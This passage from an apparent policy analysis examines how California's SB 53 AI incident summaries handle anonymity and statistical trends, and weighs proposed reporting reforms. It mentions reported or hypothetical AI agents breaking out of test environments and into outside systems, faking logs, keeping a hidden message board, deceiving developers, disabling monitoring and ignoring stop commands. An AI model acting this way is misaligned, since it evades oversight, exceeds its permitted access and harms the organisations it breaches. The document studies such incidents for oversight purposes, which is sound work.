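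The summary's anonymity can protect a developer only from the public, its customers and its competitors, because Cal OES already knows the company's name and can share the full report with other agencies. A company that mainly fears the state would gain little from it. Confidentiality also does not guarantee cooperation. A railroad version of the aviation system attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, according to Wei and Heim.

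Security is another reason for caution. If a summary linked a named developer to an unfixed weakness, attackers would know where to look. This risk justifies leaving out the weakness or waiting until the developer has fixed it, but not hiding the developer's name forever.

#### The public's claim to know

Customers might reasonably want to know which developer lost control of a model before they connect that developer's products to their own systems. Investors, employees and neighbors of an automated warehouse have similar interests. KQED noted that California requires hacked companies to disclose what happened in a data breach but has no public disclosure rule for AI incidents.

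Companies may also behave differently when someone can hold them responsible. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. This supports mandatory reporting more than public naming, since the reports went to officials.

Anonymity is also unfair to developers with no incidents. If the summary reports that a stolen model injured a patient, D and E fall under the same suspicion as C. They could announce that they had reported nothing, and if A and B then denied having had a theft, only C would be left. C loses anonymity as more of the other developers can truthfully deny the incident, and Cal OES cannot prevent this.

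#### Crash reports that name the company

Unlike California, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publicly names companies that report automated-vehicle crashes. Under an order it first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA publishes the reports in a spreadsheet that lists the vehicle's make and model and the city alongside the company's name. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold confidential business information, which may include the written description of the crash.

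NHTSA's crash data is better for holding a company accountable because it names the company, even though NHTSA may withhold the explanation of the crash. Cal OES may publish an explanation of an incident but has to withhold the developer's name.

Data that names companies can also mislead. A company with thousands of robotaxis can have more crashes than one with ten even if its cars are safer, and the spreadsheet does not adjust for miles driven. Comparing five AI developers by their number of incidents would have the same problem.

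Naming companies may also discourage candid reporting less for crashes than for AI incidents. A crash on a public road usually leaves witnesses and damage, and often a police report, so a company would struggle to hide it. When a model deceives its developer during internal use, the developer may be the only one who knows. Still, Wei and Heim recount that carmakers denied defects existed and gave confusing answers when NHTSA's rules on handing over safety documents were vague.

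A reasonable middle position for AI would be to name the company when an incident has harmed people outside it, who have a strong claim to know, and to keep internal incidents without victims anonymous. SB 53 does not let Cal OES do this in the annual summary, because it requires anonymized information whatever the harm.

#### Reputation and what the law protects

SB 53's list of protected interests includes trade secrets and cybersecurity but not reputation. If a reader recognized a developer in the summary from a newspaper story, the developer might be embarrassed, but Cal OES would not have supplied the name.

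Cal OES could therefore write the summary assuming that readers will identify some of the companies. For each detail, it could ask whether publishing it would compromise a protected interest if everyone knew which developer was involved. By that test, it could publish that logs were altered at A, because A has already moved its logs out of its models' reach. It could also publish that a contractor's password was involved at C, because C has since restricted contractors' access. B is still investigating how its model copied a password, so Cal OES might withhold the method until B has fixed the weakness.

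## Whether yearly counts can show an industry-wide trend

CalMatters (2025) wrote that Cal OES's annual summary may clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction. Once there are two summaries, readers will compare their totals to see whether either problem is getting worse. They will probably have to wait until 2028, since *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1 of that year as the due date for the second summary.

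Two yearly totals can differ for many reasons besides a change in the underlying rate of incidents. To infer such a trend, a reader needs to know that the definition of an incident and companies' reporting habits stayed much the same. The reader also needs to know how much AI use each total covers and whether there were enough incidents to rule out chance.

### Changes in the definition

The Legislature could change the definition of a critical safety incident between two summaries. If a loss of control no longer had to cause injury to count, one company with a record like OpenAI's 80-plus cases could raise the total from zero to dozens, even if its models behaved the same as before.

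Cal OES could also change its interpretation without a new law. If it counted a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which it excluded in 2026, the total would rise by one because officials had interpreted the same wording differently.

If lawmakers broadened the definition, Cal OES could count incidents from the first year after the change under both the old and new definitions and publish both totals. This would be harder if they narrowed it, because companies would stop reporting incidents that no longer qualified.

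### Changes in detection and reporting

Companies can report only the incidents they notice. Anthropic discovered its three break-ins only by searching old test logs, and a similar search for reportable incidents could sharply raise the total.

Suppose developers have 20 reportable incidents every year. They notice and report 10 in the first year, then improve their monitoring and report 18 in the second. The reported total rises by 80%, even though incidents have not become more common.

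Mistaking a falling count for improved safety is the more worrying error. If models got better at deceiving their developers, the developers would catch fewer cases, and the total could fall while the danger grew. A falling count of deception incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety without separate evidence that monitoring still works.

Better reporting can raise a count only slightly when almost every incident already reaches the government. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the federal aviation regulator's reporting systems, so perfect reporting would raise that total by only about 10%. There appears to be no such estimate for frontier AI, and a model's deception may leave less evidence than a wildlife collision does.

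New filers can also raise the total. If five developers averaged one incident each per year and two more companies crossed the computing threshold, the expected total would rise from five to seven at the same average. Cal OES could show how much of a change came from new filers by also publishing a total for only the developers that the law covered in both years.

The totals also depend on when Cal OES reviews each incident. An incident from 2026 that a company discovers in late 2027 could first appear in a summary published in 2029. If Cal OES cleared a backlog, the total for that period would rise. Reports must include the incident's date, so Cal OES could also sort incidents by the year they happened and revise earlier totals as late reports arrived.

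Public databases of AI incidents have larger totals but similar problems. Wei and Heim describe the main databases as voluntary and crowdsourced, and found that most of the top contributors to one came from civil society. A rise in the number of incidents recorded might mean only that volunteers or journalists were paying more attention to AI.

### Incidents per what?

Companies may use far more AI in one year than in the previous one. To account for this, analysts divide the number of incidents by a measure of how much opportunity there was for incidents, such as agent-hours. One agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour.

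The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. In this invented example, the number of incidents doubles from four to eight.

| Denominator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Incident rate, year 1 | Incident rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use | 20 | 25 | 0.20 per model | 0.32 per model |
| Evaluations run | 50,000 | 80,000 | 8 per 100,000 | 10 per 100,000 |
| Users | 400 million | 800 million | 1 per 100 million | 1 per 100 million |
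| Agent-hours | 10 million | 40 million | 4 per 10 million | 2 per 10 million |

Incidents double, while the rate per model rises by 60%, the rate per user stays the same and the rate per agent-hour falls by half. A critic could truthfully report that incidents had doubled, and a company that its industry's agents had become twice as safe.

The best denominator depends on the kind of incident. The number of models that companies store seems suitable for thefts of model weights, and the total hours that agents worked for losses of control. For deception during internal use, counting only the hours that agents worked inside the company would make more sense.

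Agent-hours are an imperfect measure, though. A newer model may do ten times as much in an hour as an older one, and a developer can give the same task to one agent or split it among hundreds. Comparisons over several years would be especially unreliable if models kept getting faster.

SB 53 does not require companies to give Cal OES any of these figures for calculating incident rates. The four required items in an incident report describe only the incident. Developers must publish a document with each new model, so a reader could roughly count released models, but the count would miss models used only internally. Cal OES could ask each developer for its yearly agent-hours and publish the sum. Companies might object that their own figures are trade secrets, but the sum would reveal much less about any one company.

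A count is sometimes more informative than a rate. The number of incidents per agent-hour helps a customer judge how risky it is to use an agent for an hour, but eight injuries are worse than four however many hours the agents worked. For incidents that could kill thousands of people, the yearly count probably matters more to the public than the rate.

### How much chance can change a small count

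Even if the definition, reporting and exposure all stayed the same, the count would vary from year to year. The usual model for rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If incidents happen at a true rate of λ a year, meaning the average over many years under the same conditions, the probability of exactly *k* incidents in one year is:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

Here e is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*, with 0! equal to 1.

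#### What a zero means

The first total may well be zero because the legal definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Under a Poisson model with a true rate of λ incidents a year, the probability of a year with none is e^(−λ), which equals 5% when λ = ln(20), or about 3.0. A total of zero is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to about three a year.

The probability of two years in a row with a count of zero is e^(−2λ), so a second zero count lowers the limit to about 1.5 incidents a year. That still allows an average of three incidents every two years, each of which could involve a death.

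Small totals above zero are also imprecise. For a count of six incidents, the standard two-sided 95% interval for the true rate is about 2.2 to 13.1 a year.

#### Comparing two years

An exact test can show whether a rise from one year to the next is larger than chance would easily produce. If the true rate has not changed and the two periods are equally long, each incident is equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. The test calculates the probability that chance alone would put at least as many of the incidents in the second year as actually occurred then.

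Suppose there was one incident in the first year and seven in the second. Eight incidents can fall into two years in 2^8 = 256 equally likely ways. The first year gets no incidents in one of these ways and exactly one in eight of them, so the probability that it gets at most one is 9/256, or 3.5%. This is below the usual limit of 5%. With six incidents in the second year instead of seven, the probability would be 8/128, or 6.3%, which is above the limit.

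| First year | Second year must reach | Probability if the rate is unchanged | Probability with one incident fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 7 | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 4.6% | 7.3% |

A jump from two incidents to eight would make headlines, but it would narrowly fail this test.

A similar test works for the invented agent-hour figures. Year 2 had 40 million of the 50 million hours, so if the rate had not changed, each incident would have had an 80% chance of falling in that year. The probability of eight or fewer of the 12 incidents falling in year 2 would then be about 21%, so chance could also easily explain the apparent halving of the rate per agent-hour.

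#### How often the test would miss a real doubling

If the true rate doubles from two incidents a year to four, the chance of detecting the increase depends on the first year's count, because that count determines how high the second year's count must be.

The first year has no incidents 13.5% of the time. The test then detects the doubling only if the second year has at least five, which happens 37.1% of the time at the new rate, so the chance of both is 5.0%. The same calculation gives 3.0% for a first-year count of one, 0.6% for two and 0.1% for three, and higher counts add almost nothing. In total, the test detects the doubling only about 9% of the time.

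The test is much more likely to detect a doubling when the counts are larger. It would detect a rise from 10 to 20 incidents about half the time, and a rise from 20 to 40 roughly 80% of the time.

Cal OES could get larger numbers by combining years, since Poisson counts can be added together. Ten years at two incidents a year would give about 20 incidents, and ten more at four a year would give about 40. An 80% chance of detecting that doubling would require 20 annual summaries, but the state's register lists due dates for only 12.

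#### Is the test too strict?

A legislator might reasonably object that a 5% limit on false alarms suits a scientific journal better than a safety agency, because missing a real increase in dangerous incidents could lead to deaths, while a false alarm might lead only to a few hearings. The exact test is also stricter than 5% at low counts. If the true rate stayed at two incidents a year, the test would give a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

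But a much looser rule, treating any increase as a trend, would not be very informative. If the underlying rate doubled from two incidents a year to four, this rule would detect the change about 73% of the time. It would also raise a false alarm about 40% of the time when the rate had not changed. A legislator who saw an increase could reasonably ask Cal OES what had happened, but would have only weak evidence that AI was becoming more dangerous.

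### Linked incidents and dominant companies

The Poisson model assumes that incidents are independent, and AI incidents often won't be. Companies run many copies of the same model, so one flaw can cause the same failure in many places. A supplier's mistake can also cause several incidents, as when an outside testing company's error led to all three of Anthropic's break-ins.

Suppose the total rises from three incidents to 12. This easily passes the exact test, since the probability of a rise at least this large by chance is 1.8%. But if each flaw caused three incidents, the number of independent flaws rose only from one to four. The probability of that is 19%, so the apparent trend could easily be chance.

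Linked incidents also make the yearly totals more erratic. If an average of two flaws appear per year and each causes three incidents, the yearly total averages 6, but its variance is 18 instead of the 6 expected under the Poisson model. Cal OES could reduce this problem by publishing the number of separate causes alongside the number of incidents, if it knew the causes.

A single company can create an apparent industry trend in much the same way. In this example, A's incidents increase and nobody else's do.

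| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 10 |

The total passes the test, but without developer A's incidents it stays at two. A may have released a badly flawed model or bought better monitoring software. Either way, a new rule for the whole industry might be the wrong response.

Because the annual summary must be anonymous, readers may not be able to check for this. Cal OES could help by stating how many developers reported more incidents than the year before. In this case the number would be one, so readers would know not to describe the rise as industry-wide, although some might guess which company it was.

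With so few companies, even that figure would rarely prove a broad trend. If each of five developers' counts were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would rise by chance 3.1% of the time (1 in 32), and at least four would rise 19% of the time. Only a rise at all five would therefore be significant at the 5% level, and a developer that reported zero in both years would not count as a rise.

### Five decades of reports on nuclear incidents

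The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long experience with small yearly counts of serious events. It regulates nuclear power plants and the use of radioactive material in medicine and industry, partly through agreements with states. A 1974 law requires it to report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress, meaning unscheduled events that it considers significant for public health or safety. It published its first criteria for identifying them in 1977. The reports were quarterly until a 1995 law made them annual.

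#### The threshold and recent counts

The NRC's current policy statement, *Abnormal Occurrence Reporting* (2025), defines an abnormal occurrence as an event that seriously weakens the safeguards that protect people's health or safety. Its specific criteria include an unintended radiation dose of 50 millisieverts to a fetus and a reactor event with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the core.

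Unlike SB 53, the policy also lets the NRC treat a series of minor events as an abnormal occurrence if together they raise a major safety concern. The NRC can therefore report a worrying pattern before any single event is serious enough to qualify.

The NRC's yearly counts of abnormal occurrences have been small and steady. It reported eight for fiscal year 2021 (NRC, 2022), nine for 2022 in a later notice, and eleven for 2023 (NRC, 2024). Its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) listed eight, and the fiscal year 2025 report listed nine.

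These five totals average nine. A Poisson count with that average typically varies by about three in either direction, so chance alone is enough to explain the differences between years. After a year with eight events, the next year would have needed 18 for the exact test to show a significant increase.

For 2021, the NRC also reported that the year's six medical events represented about 0.005% of the relevant procedures performed annually in the United States. That implies only about 120,000 procedures, which looks low given how common diagnostic scans are, and the NRC did not explain the estimate in its news release. Still, readers can judge the risk to a patient better from even a rough rate than from the count alone.

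#### Late discoveries, linked events and new criteria

A small series of yearly counts can easily mislead. For example, three of the nine events in the 2025 total happened in 2023. King (2026), in *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, attributed the delay in reporting one of them to staff oversight. In another case, the NRC was not notified immediately, and its database contractor did not recognize until January 2026 that the event met the criteria. New York reported the third as an abnormal occurrence only after new dose calculations.

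All three events took place before fiscal 2023 ended that September. If the others happened in the years the NRC reported them, moving these three to 2023 changes the totals for 2023 to 2025 from 11, 8 and 9 to 14, 8 and 6, which turns a flat series into a steady decline. The probability of a fall at least as large as that from 14 to 6 occurring by chance is 5.8%, just above the 5% limit.

King also described more frequent database reviews and a new screening process. These should help the NRC catch events sooner, so a higher total in the next few years might partly reflect better screening.

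Two of the 2025 events had the same cause. A physician at a Dallas hospital discovered that three radiation treatments had each hit the wrong part of a patient's brain. That discovery led the hospital to search its records, where it found a similar error that it had missed seven months earlier. The hospital attributed both events to a software fault that had broken the link between two kinds of scan. That one fault produced four misdirected treatments, which were counted as two abnormal occurrences.

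The NRC also changed its criteria, using the 2017 version for the 2024 report and revised medical criteria for the 2025 one. The number of medical events fell from seven to four. Hospitals may have become safer, or the new wording may have excluded some events. Chance is also a good explanation, since a fall at least that large would happen about 27% of the time if the rate had not changed.

#### How the NRC looks for trends

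The NRC looks for trends in a database of all reportable events involving nuclear materials, rather than relying on abnormal occurrences. Most events in the database are much less serious. According to the NRC's policy statement, reports of problems such as instrument malfunctions are useful for monitoring trends even when the events may not be significant for public safety. *Annual Report to the Commission on Licensee Performance* (Lubinski, 2024) lists the 11 abnormal occurrences from fiscal 2023 without testing them for a trend.

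Lubinski's report describes how analysts allowed for random variation by fitting a straight line to ten years of yearly totals and checking whether its slope was statistically significant at the 95% level. The total number of events had fallen significantly, as had the numbers in two of the seven categories, transportation events and lost, abandoned or stolen material. Medical events, overexposures and releases of material showed no trend, and no category showed a significant increase.

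The NRC was also cautious about a year-over-year rise in events at nuclear fuel facilities. The number of operating sites had grown from six to eight, and earthquakes in New Mexico had caused two of the notifications. Lubinski wrote that the staff therefore did not consider the increase a trend in the companies' performance. Two new developers could affect California's counts just as much, since the law covers only about five.

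Only 13 of 39 states answered a new survey about serious enforcement actions, so Lubinski concluded that it was impossible to identify a trend.

The NRC can describe rare, severe events individually because it has many more minor events to use for statistics. Under SB 53, California receives reports of only the severe ones. Requiring reports of less serious incidents would produce larger counts, but the new definition would make them hard to compare with earlier years. If Cal OES applied the NRC's ten-year method to yearly data, it would not have enough summaries until 2036.

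### What small counts are still good for

Some conclusions do not require a trend, because one confirmed incident is enough to show that a type of incident occurs. If Cal OES reviewed a single case in which a model had disabled its developer's monitoring during ordinary internal use, that would show that this does not happen only in artificial tests. A count of zero would not show that it happens only in tests, since zero is compatible with a rate of up to three a year.

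A single severe case can also justify a change in policy. If an agent injured someone because it ignored a command to stop, lawmakers could require a physical off switch without waiting to see whether such injuries were becoming more common. They would need to know that the danger was real and that the switch would work at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and the governor both called for broader reporting after the Hugging Face break-in, even though it did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

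Lawmakers could overreact to the incident that gets the most attention, which may be a freak accident. A description of the cause helps them judge whether it was. For example, if an agent ignored a command to stop because of a loose cable, they might leave the matter to the company. If it had learned in training that stopping lowered its score, other developers' models might have the same problem.

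A reader can learn a lot from a few cases in the NRC's reports. In one, a hospital in Kansas City required a negative pregnancy test before it gave a patient radioactive iodine for thyroid cancer. The test was negative, but the patient had conceived only about two days earlier, too recently for most tests to detect. The hospital had followed its procedure, so other hospitals with the same rule could check theirs for the same gap. They could not have learned about it from a table listing one unintended exposure.

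In another case, a technologist in Nebraska gave a cancer patient the wrong radioactive drug because the hospital stored two such drugs in the same area. Staff also skipped a required check. The hospital now makes two people confirm the drug and sign a form before treatment.

Descriptions like these can be useful without names. New York's health department withheld the name and city of the hospital in its case, citing state law. The NRC could still explain that a treatment meant for one side of a patient's liver had also reached the other side, probably because of reduced blood flow in an artery, and that earlier scans had shown no sign that this would happen.

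## Proposed changes to incident reporting and their effect on the summary

Most of the 2026 proposals to change SB 53's incident reporting concern what developers must tell the state, and few concern what the state must publish. But any of these proposals would change the annual summary, because Cal OES can summarize only the incidents it learns about.

The changes will probably come too late for the first summary, and perhaps for the second. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, 2026, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story. California laws passed in a regular session usually take effect the following January 1, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. A special session could be faster, and Newsom raised the possibility of one in September (Kuang,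 *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting."

### Which events companies would have to report

In a September executive order, California asked for advice on a definition that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents," including those that large developers had recently reported. The Government Operations Agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it prepared in consultation with four outside experts and Cal OES. The report recommends more incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. Neither the Governor's list of its main proposals nor the longer list in the CalMatters story includes a change to the annual summary.

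OpenAI's request, published on August 21, was narrower. The Next Web reported that the company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. More generally, they want companies to report whatever would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as a model's unexpected ability to hack or a failed safeguard.

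*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends expanding incident reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

The table applies these proposals to two real cases from 2026 and two invented ones. The answers are rough, because a bill could word each proposal in several ways.

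| Event | Executive order | OpenAI | Arnold and Llerena | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model under test files 20 real visa applications | Probably | Probably not | Probably | Possibly |
| A thief copies a model's weights but hurts nobody | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| A model edits its own logs during internal use, causing no harm | Possibly | No | Probably | Probably |

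OpenAI's proposal would mainly add break-ins at other organizations to the incidents reported. These are some of the easiest incidents to trace, because the victim can talk about them. Hugging Face announced its breach five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible, so an anonymized description in the summary would not have hidden which companies were involved.

The proposal would still add something, because companies don't always disclose break-ins promptly. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

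Including internal near misses would add more new information to the summary, because the public rarely hears about them. Readers would also have little public information to match them with, which would make the developers harder to identify. Near misses are therefore the best addition on both counts, provided that lawmakers can define them sensibly.

### How many near misses are there?

Wei and Heim's definition of a near miss does not require the possible harm to be serious, so taken literally, it could cover a huge number of small errors by AI agents. The federal guidance that Hoefer describes is narrower, covering events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an agent compromising its operator's controls.

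Depending on the wording, Cal OES could receive 40 reports a year or 40,000. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey, 2026) cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behavior at frontier labs. If companies reported 20,000 events and Cal OES spent half an hour on each, the review alone would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five full-time employees.

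Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency limited power to refine the reporting rules. The agency could stop requiring reports of a type of event once experts understood it well, and add new types as they emerged. This would keep the summary focused on new risks, but each change would make the total harder to compare with earlier years, so Cal OES would need to list the changes in every summary.

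Cal OES could also sort reports by severity as they arrive. Ziosi and colleagues include the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. If Cal OES published a count for each severity level, readers could see the few serious incidents even when there were many minor ones. Severity levels would also reveal less about a company than descriptions would, although a single incident at the highest level would prompt many guesses about which company was involved.

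### Finding out what went wrong

A 48-hour deadline would help officials respond, but it could leave the summary with less information about causes. Two days after discovering an incident, a company may know little more than that it happened. Because amended reports are optional, Cal OES might never receive a more complete report.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that when quick reporting would interfere with fixing the problem, the company could first send a simple notice, then a fuller report once it has dealt with the incident or if officials ask for one. The state could combine this with the 48-hour deadline and base the summary on the second report.

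They also list questions that a fuller report could answer, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how the company detected the breach, how long that took and whether there had been earlier warnings. Cal OES could publish many of the answers as totals, such as a statement that in four of nine break-ins, the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. That would tell the Legislature a lot about the quality of companies' monitoring without identifying anyone.

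Companies may not have kept the evidence to answer these questions. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require reports but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must keep and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had fixed them.

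Of these proposals, independent investigation would probably improve the summary most. In six days at OpenAI, METR uncovered the agents' message board and their faked logs, neither of which would fit naturally in a short incident report. The drawback is that a published investigation normally names the company. Cal OES could still leave the name out of its summary, but readers could easily identify the company by comparing the two documents.

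GovAI also wants more reliable agent attribution, which means identifying which agent took an action. If a hacked business could tell whose agent had attacked it, fewer incidents would go unreported. The business could also name the developer publicly, even if Cal OES left the name out of its summary.

Investigations could also test competing explanations of the 2026 break-ins. Thallam's *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented, rather than from models outsmarting their developers. If so, companies mainly need to set up their tests properly, but if a model has defeated a well-built environment, they may need to stop running it.

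Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymize and aggregate their own reports, so that nobody is punished for looking for problems. This could make the summary worse. If Cal OES received only anonymous totals, it could not ask a company about an incident, spot duplicates or check whether one developer was behind an increase. That might be acceptable for minor near misses, but for serious incidents Cal OES needs to know which company is reporting and what happened.

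### A worked example: from two incidents to 40

Suppose the current definition produces two critical safety incidents a year, and a wider duty adds 38 near misses at the same five developers.

| Developer | Critical safety incidents | Near misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 38 | 40 |

#### Trends become easier to detect

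After a year with two incidents, the next year's count would have to reach nine to pass the test from the previous section. After a year with 40, it would have to reach 58, a 45% rise. The chance of detecting a true doubling would be about 9% starting from two incidents and about 97% starting from 40.

That assumes the events are independent, and near misses may be even more closely linked to each other than serious incidents are. If each flaw caused four near misses, 40 near misses would come from only ten flaws, and the chance of detecting a doubling would be closer to one in two.

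The jump from two to 40 would come from the new law, so Cal OES should keep publishing the two critical safety incidents separately. A's 20 near misses might also reflect good monitoring rather than dangerous models.

#### Companies remain identifiable

The larger total protects the companies better because A, after subtracting its own incidents from 40, would learn only that the other companies had 19 in total. From a total of two, it could work out that exactly one incident had happened elsewhere.

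Subtraction still works on smaller categories. Suppose the near misses include four attempted thefts of model weights, three at C and one at E. If Cal OES published that total, C could subtract its own three and learn that one attempt happened at another company. If E then mentioned a failed intrusion in a blog post, C could make a good guess that the attempt was at E.

A summary of 40 events would not support much more detail. With 96 possible combinations of legal category, internal-use flag and month, many of the events would share their combination with no other event.

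Readers could also use a news story about a warehouse accident to identify B's critical safety incident just as easily as before. Cal OES could hide that incident by merging it with the near misses, but the Legislature could not then tell an injury from a near miss.

Widening the reporting duty makes companies much harder to identify only if more companies have to report. Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent incident reporting on open models and AI agents in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If 50 companies reported instead of five, a reader would need about 5.6 bits of information to identify one, up from 2.3. Most would be much less famous than OpenAI, which would also make them harder to identify.

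### Changes to the summary itself

Lawmakers or Cal OES could also change the summary directly. Such changes have received much less attention than the reporting threshold, and no one seems to have proposed most of them.

| Change | Closest existing proposal | Would it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| The same table every year | CSET's standard categories | No |
| Exposure figures, such as agent-hours | None known, though the state's November report proposes a related disclosure | Yes, if developers must supply them |
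| Details pooled over several years | None known | No |
| Case descriptions agreed with the company | None known | Not if Cal OES reads "aggregated" loosely |
| Naming the company after a delay | None known | Yes |

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended in 2024 that AI incident reports use a standardized classification system and disclose a standard set of information. The idea would suit California's summary well, though CSET was not writing about it. If the summary included a table with the same rows every year, readers could distinguish a category with no incidents from one that Cal OES had decided not to mention. Cal OES would have to mark withheld numbers clearly, and it should not publish a small count merely because the table has a cell for it.

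The state's November report recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Cal OES could then divide the number of incidents during that work by the industry's total computing power for it to get a rough incident rate. The total would be of little use for incidents in products that customers use, where agent-hours would be a better denominator. Publishing an industry total would not identify the company behind any incident, although each developer could subtract its own share to find the combined figure for the others.

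With two incidents a year, Cal OES might have to pool several years of reports before it could safely publish a breakdown. If a wider reporting duty raised that number to 40, it could publish some categories every year and pool only the critical safety incidents. That would remove much of the delay that makes pooling unattractive.

Cal OES could show a company a draft description of its incident and ask it to point out errors, trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses. This would help the office obey SB 53's ban on publishing those secrets and weaknesses. But a company might use the process to stall or to make the incident sound trivial. A deadline of, say, 30 days would help, as long as Cal OES kept the final decision. Even an agreed description could be easy to trace to the company, so the company should see any detail that might identify it.

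The state could name the companies after three years, when most of the weaknesses would be fixed and the public could still hold someone responsible. But naming one company could expose others. If Cal OES revealed in 2030 that Company A had reported three of the four deception cases from 2027, readers would know that the fourth happened at another company. Releasing all of a year's names together would be safer. Companies that expect to be named might also be less candid in their reports, so the state could limit the rule to incidents that harmed outsiders.

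### Reading several states' summaries together

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, they define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way as SB 53, but give companies 72 hours to report. It is less clear whether either state will publish a summary like California's. If one does, readers can compare summaries that cover many of the same events.

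Readers should not add the states' totals together, because more than one state may count the same incident. If three states each counted the same six incidents, the sum would be 18. The same incident could also appear in different years' summaries. If a company discovered an incident on December 28, 2027, its report would be due on December 31 in New York but not until January 12, 2028 in California.

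Readers could also compare different states' summaries to work out what each one withholds. In the earlier invented example, with six incidents, California might publish only the total and the fact that none was a catastrophe. Suppose Illinois withheld its total but published four cases of deception. A reader with both summaries could work out that the other two incidents were thefts or losses of control, which count only if someone was injured or killed.

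Summaries from states that cover different developers could reveal even more. If another state required reports only from developers with high revenue and counted five incidents where California counted six, readers might conclude that the sixth came from a small developer. They could then identify the company if only one small developer has trained a model large enough to fall under California's law.

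The states could prevent some of this by agreeing to withhold the same numbers and use the same reporting period. A common table would make that easier.

More than one summary would also have benefits. If Illinois counted a break-in that California had excluded under nearly identical wording, legislators would learn that the definition was unclear, which would be worth knowing even if it made the company easier to identify.

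### Objections to a wider duty

California's current incident report takes only a few lines, so it is easy to file. But reconstructing thousands of agent actions is expensive, and SB 53's reporting duty also applies to developers with little revenue. Requiring full investigations only for serious events would limit the cost. Arnold and Llerena also favor periodic reports for less urgent matters. Large developers could report near misses on the same schedule as the summaries of internal-use risks they already send Cal OES.

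**Information useful to attackers.** Details of a near miss can show an attacker exactly what to try. Cal OES can leave these details out of the summary, but hackers might still try to steal the reports it holds. This risk is a good reason to protect the reports well and to delay some technical details until the company has fixed the weakness, but not to keep the number of near misses secret.

Fear of legal liability may make companies less candid in their reports. Hoefer warns that a frank account of what failed, and when engineers knew about it, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies have good reason to take this seriously after the Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI. The problem is worse for near misses, because the company may be the only one that knows about them.

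GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. A broad safe harbor could let a company escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it promptly. Protecting reports of near misses would be easier to justify, because there is no injured person whose legal claim could be blocked.

Companies prefer federal rules because they would rather file one report than three, and Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that states often lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security. OpenAI wants a national law, but The Next Web reports that the company supports compatible state laws in the meantime, an approach it calls "reverse federalism." That seems sensible while there is no federal requirement to replace the state laws. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that no federal law clearly required companies to report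 AI breakouts.

### The federal disclosure process

The White House is working on a process for developers to report AI incidents, but it does not appear to have published a finished one by early December. In October, its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design the process.

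The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies (the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) released voluntary guidance on how to handle incidents that happen while developers train or evaluate advanced agents. The federal guidance sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the agencies. The agencies also ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, investigate root causes and write after-action reports.

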